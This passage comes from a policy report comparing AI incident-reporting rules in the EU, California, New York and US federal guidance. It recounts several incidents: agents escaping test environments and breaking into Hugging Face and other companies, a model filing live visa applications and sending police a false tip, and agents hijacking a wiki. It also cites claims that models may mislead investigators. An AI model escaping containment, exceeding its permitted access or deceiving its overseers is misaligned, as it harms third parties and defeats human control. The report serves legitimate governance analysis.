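The Act does not specify how many days "without undue delay" allows. A voluntary Code of Practice published by the Commission in July 2025 gives providers more detailed guidance. Hennis points out that the Code mentions near misses three times, while the Act never mentions them. For example, a company that signs the Code must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable, but it only has to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

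The Code also suggests that companies look for problems outside their own logs, for example by monitoring public forums, social media and software repositories. This could help developers of open-weight models, who can't see most of their models' conversations.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing their safety protocols.

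A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
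- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

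The report must describe the incident, give its date, and state whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law firm O'Melveny explains that members of the public can also report incidents, and that a large developer that breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The public won't see the reports, because the law exempts them from records requests. The state can share them with lawmakers, the governor and other agencies, though CalMatters (2025) notes that officials may first remove what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will report on the incidents it has been told about.

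New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. An earlier version tied these incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition, so New York will receive reports sooner than California does, but on few additional kinds of event.

### The US federal process

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to remedy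 any harm. Days later, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing so.

The demand came from a White House task force, not an act of Congress. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving.

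The practices also define a near miss, as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. They ask developers to:

- preserve evidence and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter
- reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause
- write a report afterwards
- strengthen their controls before the system runs again

The visa applications appear to fit this definition, though they would fall far short of California's unless the model had also deceived its developer. The federal practices therefore cover many more events than either state law, but they are voluntary.

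A reporting deadline also does little good if the company is slow to notice an incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a two-month delay in noticing would not by itself make a report late. Companies can't rely on automated monitoring to prevent such delays. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

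The main duties compare as follows:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities, or in some cases to the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | No practical effect until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models to the AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
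| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers to the state | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal practices | Developers to NIST, the NSA and CISA | None in law, though the White House demands immediate disclosure | Voluntary |

### The Hugging Face breach

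In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking skills. The AI agents in the test, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, escaped the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had carried out the entire attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

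California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief. The wording of SB 53 makes it easy to see why:

| California's category | How the breach compares |
|---|---|
| Access to model weights that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
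| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was reported hurt |
| Deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Escaping a test environment is not enough without deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The deception category is the most debatable. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and a hacking test is not necessarily designed to provoke deception. But California would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

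OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all. One difficulty is that the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and OpenAI had not released one of the two models. It is also unclear whether breaking into a company's servers amounts to "serious harm to property" or to any other result in the Act's definition.

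The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their summer incidents were insufficient. It sent both companies requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. By late November, the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A regulator with an effective reporting system would already have had these basic facts four months after the breach.

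OpenAI published its own account, and METR published an investigation in August. The investigations, which GovAI describes as limited and voluntary, produced concrete safety lessons but left important questions open. EU law does not require an independent investigation after an incident, nor does it require the developer to share what it learns with competitors, so another company could make the same mistake without seeing the evidence.

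GovAI also notes that the public learned of this and other recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that AI agents had broken into, government testers and the developers' own announcements. The public did not learn of them through mandatory reports, although such reports may have informed officials.

### How serious is serious enough?

In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over and filled with their messages. Hennis doubts that the company had to file it, since nobody had died, no infrastructure had failed and the damage to property was hard to see. The Commission did not say which article the report came under or when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

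The same month, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported another event, the "RubyGems" security incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It added that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two events differently. But because the threshold is so vague, the number of reports a company files depends partly on how cautious its lawyers are. A developer that reports every strange event will look more dangerous than one that reports only deaths.

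### Harms with no reporting duty

These laws are a poor fit for the harms that people document most often. The table compares the EU and state rules with the kinds of cases described earlier.

| Harm | EU AI Act | California and New York frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | A ban on the tools, but a report only if one of the most capable models causes a serious incident | No duty |
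| Fraud with cloned voices and faces | Usually no duty | No duty below catastrophic scale |
| Hacking by people using AI | A duty only if one of the most capable models leads to a serious incident | Usually no duty |
| Suicide or self-harm after chatbot conversations | A possible duty for the most capable models | No duty |
| Wrongful arrest after facial recognition | A likely duty from December 2027 | No duty |
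| Military strikes | No duty, because the Act excludes military systems | No duty |
| Slow harms, such as lost learning | Usually no duty | No duty |

Fraud is the clearest gap in these reporting duties. The FBI's fraud figures depend on victims choosing to file complaints. A company that catches a fraudster cloning voices on its service can close the account without telling any AI regulator. If a fraudster runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has anything to report.

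The EU definition includes deaths to which a system "indirectly" leads, so a provider of one of the most capable models might have to report a suicide that followed long conversations with its chatbot. But the provider makes the first judgment about the cause, and in the Raine case OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The maker of a smaller companion app may have no such duty if its own model is less capable.

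California has a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will help measure how often crises come up in conversations, but not how often chatbots cause harm.

The EU's rules on facial recognition could eventually produce an official record of wrongful identifications by police, which the United States lacks. The record would still depend on someone recognising each error and telling the provider.

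Other laws may fill some of the gaps. In the United States, the order on self-driving cars requires crash reports. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Under such laws, an AI incident can be reported because of the damage it caused, even if nobody classifies it as an AI incident.

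### Why the thresholds are narrow

The EU gave cost as the main reason for its delay. According to Regulation 2026/1744, technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities, so keeping to the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. The regulation also dropped the plan for a compulsory monitoring template, so that companies could fit their monitoring to their own organisation.

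This is a reasonable argument for postponing detailed design requirements, but it is weaker for serious incidents, because a company can report a death to an authority without a technical standard. The flexible template also lets companies record incidents in different ways, which makes them hard for investigators to compare. Sidhu and colleagues identify the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap for this reason.

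Politics may also have mattered, since a stricter law might not have passed. McKay reports in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53, and an earlier, more controversial California bill had failed after industry opposition.

A low threshold could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies already have this problem with their own monitoring, because people have to check large numbers of automatic alerts. If every wrong answer from a chatbot counted, an authority would receive millions of reports and probably read very few.

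A law can set different reporting rules for different events, depending on how serious they are. The order on self-driving cars, for example, requires reports of the worst crashes within days and allows a month for some minor ones. AI developers could report deaths at once and send regular summaries of near misses. GovAI wants reporting laws to include near misses, which other high-risk industries already monitor systematically.

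Confidentiality is the hardest problem. A useful report on the Hugging Face breach would explain how the agents got out, which could help an attacker or a competitor. It would also record what engineers knew and when. Hoefer notes that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident, so a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to report only what the law requires.

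To reassure companies, the EU's Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may help a company's public image, but a court can still consider the facts in the report if a plaintiff obtains it. California protects companies more by keeping the reports out of public records, but this also keeps them from researchers who could use them to check a developer's claims.

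However, reports can be kept confidential even when the threshold for reporting is low. An authority could receive many confidential reports and publish only totals, with enough detail to show which failures recur. California's planned report could publish such totals from 2027, but a year with several breaches like the one at Hugging Face could still produce a total of zero under the present definition.

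## Proposals for wider monitoring

Most proposals for wider monitoring address one of two problems. The first is that information about an AI system is scattered among several organisations, so nobody sees the whole path from the model to the harm. The second is that these organisations often have good reasons to keep their information to themselves.

### Linking data on models, applications and harm

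Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, start with the first problem. They want governments to collect three kinds of information and connect them: which applications and industries use a model, what people do with those applications, and what harm follows. Whittlestone and Clark had ruled out access to private company data, but Stein and colleagues want governments to request it and, where necessary, require it. Their examples include:

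| Data | Who usually has it | What it could show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of requests | The company hosting the model | Which applications are growing | The figures are coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Requests by industry | The company hosting the model | Whether a critical industry relies too heavily on AI | Competitors could learn where the gaps in the market are |
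| Purpose of requests, such as screening CVs | The application's developer | Which uses regulators should examine first | Competitors could benefit here too |
| Tools an application can use, such as a web browser | The application's developer | How far it could act without a person | The details may be proprietary |
| Anonymised conversations, shared with consent | The application's developer | Flattery, overreliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and volunteers may not be typical users |
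| Refused requests and closed accounts | The company running the service | The scale of misuse | Companies may look less hard for misuse if they have to report it |

A government could start by asking companies to share data voluntarily. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives combined data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues warn that voluntary requests depend on goodwill, so officials may get most of their information from companies that are on good terms with them.

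### Tracing a scam back to a model

Here is an invented case. Parents across a country receive letters that pose as their school's finance office and demand overdue fees.

1. Parents complain to the national fraud office, and 450 of them attach the letter. They can't tell that AI wrote it, but analysts notice the same odd phrases in every copy.
2. The office sends those phrases to the companies that host AI models, and each company searches its own records. One finds that a marketing application requested 40,000 such letters in three weeks.
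3. The host can see the application but not its customers. The application's developer searches its accounts and finds 12 that asked for the letters.
4. The developer closes the accounts and preserves the records, which the police obtain with a court order. The fraud office warns schools, and the model's developer adds the scam to its tests.

Linking the records also shows how often a letter led to a complaint. If the fraudsters sent all 40,000 letters, about 1.1% of them (450) led to a complaint with a copy attached. The fraud office had only the number of complaints and the host had only the number of letters, so neither could calculate this rate alone. If complaints doubled the following year, the office could check whether the number of letters had also doubled or whether parents had become more willing to complain.

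The search could fail if the fraudsters rewrote each letter, or if the host had promised its customers not to keep their text. A real school might also have used the same phrases, so investigators should treat a match as a lead rather than proof. Stein and colleagues also want governments to encourage watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated material, but rewriting could remove those too.

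If the fraudsters ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the hosts would find nothing. But many people use open-weight models through cloud companies, which do process usage data, as Stein and colleagues point out. The gap in monitoring is therefore smaller than the term "open-weight" suggests, though a careful criminal would exploit it by running the model locally.

Parts of this system exist, but the linked version is still a proposal. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI, and Anthropic has let outside researchers study grouped conversations.

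### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has a good solution to the second problem. If a pilot mishears an instruction and descends too low, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could fine them or suspend their licence even if nobody is hurt, so the pilot has a strong reason not to report the mistake.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the agency gets such pilots to come forward. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA first checks whether a report describes a crime or an accident, and if so passes it to the authorities with the names included. Otherwise, its staff can use the contact details on a strip of the form to ask the pilot questions. They stamp the strip with the date, send it back and keep no copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved, alert the FAA to urgent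 hazards and publish what they learn.

The FAA may still hear about the descent from someone else, and it can then find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

- the mistake was not deliberate
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

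The returned strip proves when the pilot filed the report. The report can therefore protect the pilot if someone noticed the incident, but the pilot has to file it before knowing whether anyone did.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) describes this protection as immunity from enforcement, which overstates its scope. The FAA launched the programme in April 1975 and handed the reports to NASA under an agreement signed that August, because it expected people to report more freely to a third party. The FAA says NASA has never breached the reports' confidentiality. NASA (2021) sums up the programme's principles as voluntary, confidential, independent and non-punitive.

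Frontier AI has only parts of this arrangement:

| Feature | US aviation | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, which can't punish anyone | In the EU, an office of the Commission, which can fine companies; under the voluntary US practices, NIST, CISA and the NSA |
| Confidentiality | NASA removes names | California hides reports from the public, but officials know who sent them |
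| Protection from penalties | The FAA waives them for honest mistakes | No general equivalent |
| Who reports | Individual pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Mostly companies |

NIST is the closest equivalent to NASA, since it sets standards and does not regulate AI companies. Confidentiality would be harder to copy because there are many pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone who read an anonymous report about agents breaking into Hugging Face would know which company had sent it.

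Employees of AI companies could also report incidents as individuals, as pilots do. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. An engineer who sees a near miss may be willing to describe it before the company's lawyers have decided how to classify it.

### Required and voluntary reports in medicine

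The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report serious problems with drugs and medical devices, while doctors and patients can choose to report them. The FDA looks for patterns in these reports and can add a warning to a product or remove it from the market.

The Stanford HAI policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) recommends a similar system for AI, in which developers and the people who use their models report failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour. Under a more detailed proposal by Gailmard and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the brief, developers would at first have to report only a narrow set of severe events, and everyone else could report voluntarily. Existing agencies would handle cases in their own fields, so the FDA would receive reports about AI in medical devices.

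Collecting reports from several sources can capture most incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Reports about AI are unlikely to be as complete, because a bird strike is much easier to recognise than a false entry in a medical record.

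Collecting reports also improves safety only if someone acts on them. Stein and colleagues cite research showing that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. They add that transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a think tank, focuses on frontier developers. Its September 2026 brief followed a summer in which developers largely decided for themselves what to disclose. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a milder case in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped its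 test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

The table matches each recommendation with an event to which it could apply.

| Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Kimi K3's escape |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Gemini's attacks during a test |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI allowed voluntarily |
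| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | The five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Claude Mythos 5's attack, which Anthropic could study because it had the full record |
| Try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI's month-long delay in telling Australia about a breach of its Medicare statistics portal |
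| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Similar break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

In this design, the developer reports cases, independent investigators examine the serious ones, and somebody checks the fixes. The quality of the investigation depends heavily on the fifth recommendation. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep system documentation, agent logs, and details of the agent's tools. If an agent leaks a customer's data after following an instruction hidden in a web page, the documentation could show whether the company had tried to filter out such instructions, and the tool details could show why the agent had access to the data.

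Investigators can't rely on the model's own explanation of why it acted. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They add that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

The proposals differ on how much companies should have to report at first. Gailmard and colleagues would begin with severe events, because a broad duty could make the important reports hard to find among the rest. Arnold and Llerena reply that governments would learn little from a law covering only mass casualties or enormous losses. They seem to be right about frontier developers, since there are few of them and a short notice takes little effort. For the millions of people who use chatbots, a narrow duty plus voluntary reporting makes more sense.

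The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill introduced in June 2026, comes closer to GovAI's approach. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), it would give developers seven days to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department, which could include a model's attempts to evade control or resist shutdown. Fines could reach $2 million.

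### Reports about open-weight models and agents

GovAI's plan works only if the developer can see what its model did. Matias and Zhang wrote their October 2026 memo for New York, where the RAISE Act's coverage of a model depends partly on the computing power used to train it. They argue that this test misses much of the danger from agents. A small model with access to a company's bank account may do more damage than a large one that only answers questions, so they would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

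The proposals also call for reports from the whole supply chain. For example, a small firm might use an agent built on an open-weight model to pay its invoices, and a fraudster might hide an instruction in one invoice that makes the agent send the money to the wrong account. The model's developer would not see this, but the firm would know what it lost, the agent's maker would know which permissions the agent had, and the bank would know where the money went. If all three used the same reporting form, New York's new AI office could match their reports, warn other firms and press the agent's maker to fix the problem.

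No such standard form exists, and Matias and Zhang warn that disclosures will be unreliable without standards for incidents and for analyzing them afterwards. They also want to make reporting less burdensome and to record reporters' conflicts of interest, because the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. For instance, the agent's maker may blame the model, while the firm blames the agent.

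Repairs are also a weak point because nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model, whereas a company can update a model that runs on its own computers. Often an authority can only fix the software around the open-weight model and warn its users.

### Flaws found by outsiders

Outside researchers sometimes find a dangerous weakness before anyone exploits it. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal for reporting and tracking such flaws, modelled on "white-hat" hacking, in which people look for security holes to get them fixed. The article says that even well-meaning users find it hard to tell developers about a flaw, and even harder to get it fixed.

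In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the maker privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes the details. A report of a flaw in an AI model would need to include the model's version, the exact input and the number of attempts, since a model may fail only sometimes. A coordinator could pass the report to other developers whose models might have the same weakness. Researchers also need protection, because testing a model's limits can break its terms of use, and the company could ban them for it.

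Software security has long had monitoring of this kind. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted computers across the early internet in 1988, the US government and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to study security flaws and coordinate the response. Gailmard and colleagues also describe a more recent programme at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which since 2022 has warned more than 7,600 organisations about security weaknesses and helped remove more than three million such weaknesses.

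Flaws in AI models can be harder to repair than ordinary software bugs, which a programmer can often fix by correcting a line of code. A developer who trains a model to refuse one harmful request may find that the model still answers when the request is reworded. Publishing the details of such a flaw too early would help attackers more than users.

### Privacy and government surveillance

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting conversations only from people who agree to share them, or using methods that hide identities. Most of the other data they propose collecting are totals. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the privacy risk remains even after companies replace names or combine records, because researchers have studied ways to work out whose records they are.

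Stein and colleagues do not discuss whether officials might use the data to watch particular people. The risk differs greatly between their data points. A government could not learn anything about a particular patient from the number of requests that came from hospitals, but a breakdown by district and purpose could show that somebody in a small town had asked a chatbot about seeking asylum. The voluntary US practices also give the NSA, an intelligence agency, a role in receiving incident reports, which could discourage companies from including users' conversations.

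To protect users' privacy, companies could keep the conversations and send the government only totals, leaving out totals for small groups. A separate body could receive sensitive reports, as NASA does for aviation safety, and the law could forbid officials to use those reports for other purposes.

But NASA protects pilots by destroying records that identify them, while the fraud investigation depended on someone keeping such records, so one database can't safely serve both purposes. A public body could receive statistics without names, while the police would need a court order to get a suspect's records from the company. These protections depend on the government obeying its own rules, so in a country where it doesn't, the objection to sharing conversations is very hard to answer.

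### Cost and staff

Stanford HAI argues that a reporting system does not necessarily need a large new agency or massive spending, because a government can start small and work with partners. This is true of collecting reports, but reading them costs more. If an authority receives 50,000 reports a year and spends half an hour on each, it needs 25,000 hours of work, or about 15 full-time analysts. At that rate, a million reports a year would need about 300.

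The gap in resources between governments and companies is wide. Gailmard and colleagues report that the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic. They praise CISA for achieving a lot with a modest budget, but that budget is nearly $3 billion.

Software could sort the routine reports, as it already does in companies' own monitoring. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular summaries for most events, with fast notices only for emergencies. They also want authorities to share the reports they receive, and criticise state laws that restrict sharing. A state office can do little with a report about a model's hacking skills if nobody there can assess it.

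Wider monitoring also needs funding. Stein and colleagues caution that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. A levy on large developers would reduce that problem if the government collected it and an independent body spent it, though smaller companies would still have to spend time on reports.

### Legal exposure

A candid report can be as useful to a plaintiff suing the company as to an engineer fixing the system. Arnold and Llerena point out that reporting can also put honest companies at a disadvantage, because those that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A legal duty to report reduces this disadvantage by applying to every company, but a company that fears lawsuits or scrutiny can still disclose very little.

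IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith.

The US government's position on AI liability has been mixed. In October 2026, Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* reported that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Limiting regulatory liability would not prevent private lawsuits.

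A broad safe harbour could be unfair to victims, who might lose a claim because the company reported their injury promptly. The aviation programme avoids much of this problem by excluding accidents. AI laws could do the same by giving the strongest protection to reports of near misses, where no victim needs compensation, and preserving the right to sue over actual harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* likewise suggests separate systems for learning and accountability, since few systems manage both.

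### What companies and governments have tried

Several AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how the companies had implemented and used the agreement were unclear, so outsiders can't judge whether it works.

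Voluntary disclosure to governments has had uneven results. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face breach, but after one of its agents breached the Australian Medicare portal, the company waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before completing its own investigation. A safe harbour might not have prevented that delay if the company was waiting for certainty rather than legal advice, but a duty to send a short notice, even an incomplete one, probably would have.

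The federal channels for reporting near misses date from October 2026 and are too new to have produced results. The US experience with reporting cyberattacks suggests that the rules could take years to settle. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later officials still had not decided which incidents count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

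## Should policy focus on use rather than capability?

With better monitoring, a government would know more about the harm AI does, but it would still have to decide whom to regulate. To combat fraudsters who pose as a school's finance office, for example, a legislature could raise the penalty for sending such letters. It could make developers test, before release, whether a model will write them. Or it could make large AI companies show that they have the staff and procedures to catch people who try to use their models this way.

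A use-based rule applies to what people do with AI, while a capability-based rule applies to a model because of what it can do, or because of something easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes regulating the companies that build the most advanced models.

| | Use-based rule | Capability-based rule | Company-based rule |
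|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An activity, such as screening CVs | A feature of a model, such as more than 10²⁶ training operations | A feature of a company, such as spending over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Who must comply | Anyone who does the activity, and sometimes their suppliers | The model's developer | The company, in all its advanced AI work |
| What the regulator must know | How people across the economy use AI | Which models cross the threshold | Which companies cross the threshold, and what happens inside them |

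Laws often regulate AI on more than one basis. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems by their use and the most powerful general-purpose models by their capability. California's SB 53 combines a computing-power threshold with a revenue threshold.

The case for focusing on use combines four claims: harm depends on context, existing law forbids the harms, developers can't control what others do, and AI is hurting people now while attention goes to speculative harms. Different people make these claims, and they don't all want the same laws.

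### Harm depends on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this claim in 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to get someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary deadline reminder. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. Similarly, the homework chatbot can't tell whether a pupil who asks for an essay plans to hand it in.

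Even a model that refused to write anything false could help spread disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask the model for accurate summaries of real news stories, then add misleading context.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to law. A rule for hiring software can address discrimination because the software has a known purpose. A general-purpose model might write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with code, and each use raises different problems. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size, so a rule for the model tends to regulate those properties. A threshold for computing power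 could cover a harmless climate model and miss a bot that spreads misinformation but needs little computing power.

Companies may also switch techniques to escape a technical rule. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU rules on genetically modified crops, which covered one way of altering a plant's genes. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which the rules did not cover and which may be just as risky.

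Safety clearly depends on context, but it can also depend on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used. They also made one for sexual images of people who had not consented, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket statement excluding either is unhelpful.

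The claim is also weaker for AI agents than for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that writes a phishing email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has information about every step of the crime. A careful criminal can still hide the context, as the spies who used Claude Code did by splitting their attack into harmless-looking tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents.

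### Existing law already forbids the conduct

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues against rules on building models by comparing AI to other tools. Murder is illegal whatever weapon the killer uses, and lawmakers don't write special rules for how to make hammers. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trade practices have no exception for AI. US law took a similar approach to the internet, holding people responsible for what they did online but putting no duties on the technical protocols that carry web pages and email.

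Matt Perault works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, so his employer has a financial interest in light rules for developers. He argues in his essay that large companies can afford dozens of lawyers to deal with complicated rules while start-ups can't, which may be true even though a16z would benefit from people believing it.

A law against fraud does little good if nobody can find or arrest the fraudster. For example, OpenAI traced one scam operation to Cambodia, where US prosecutors have little power. Some harms also break no law. If a chatbot leaves pupils worse at mathematics, the company that sells it has not necessarily committed an offence.

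Existing law may also require more of developers than Perault's argument suggests. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI and Google over her son's death, the judge let most of the claims proceed under laws not written for chatbots. If courts hold developers responsible for such deaths, enforcing existing law could affect how developers build models as much as a new statute would.

### Developers cannot control what others do

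Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who compares a model's creator to the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor. None can ensure that nobody uses the product to do harm. Howard argues that if the law made the creators of general-purpose tools liable for such harm, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make these tools. He would regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

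The law has often followed this reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that telephone makers are not liable for crimes people organise by phone, because liability usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. With AI, it is also harder to trace harm to one party. A court can examine a faulty brake separately from the rest of a crashed car, but if a hospital retrains a general-purpose model on its own records and the model then gives dangerous advice, nobody can cleanly separate the developer's work from the hospital's.

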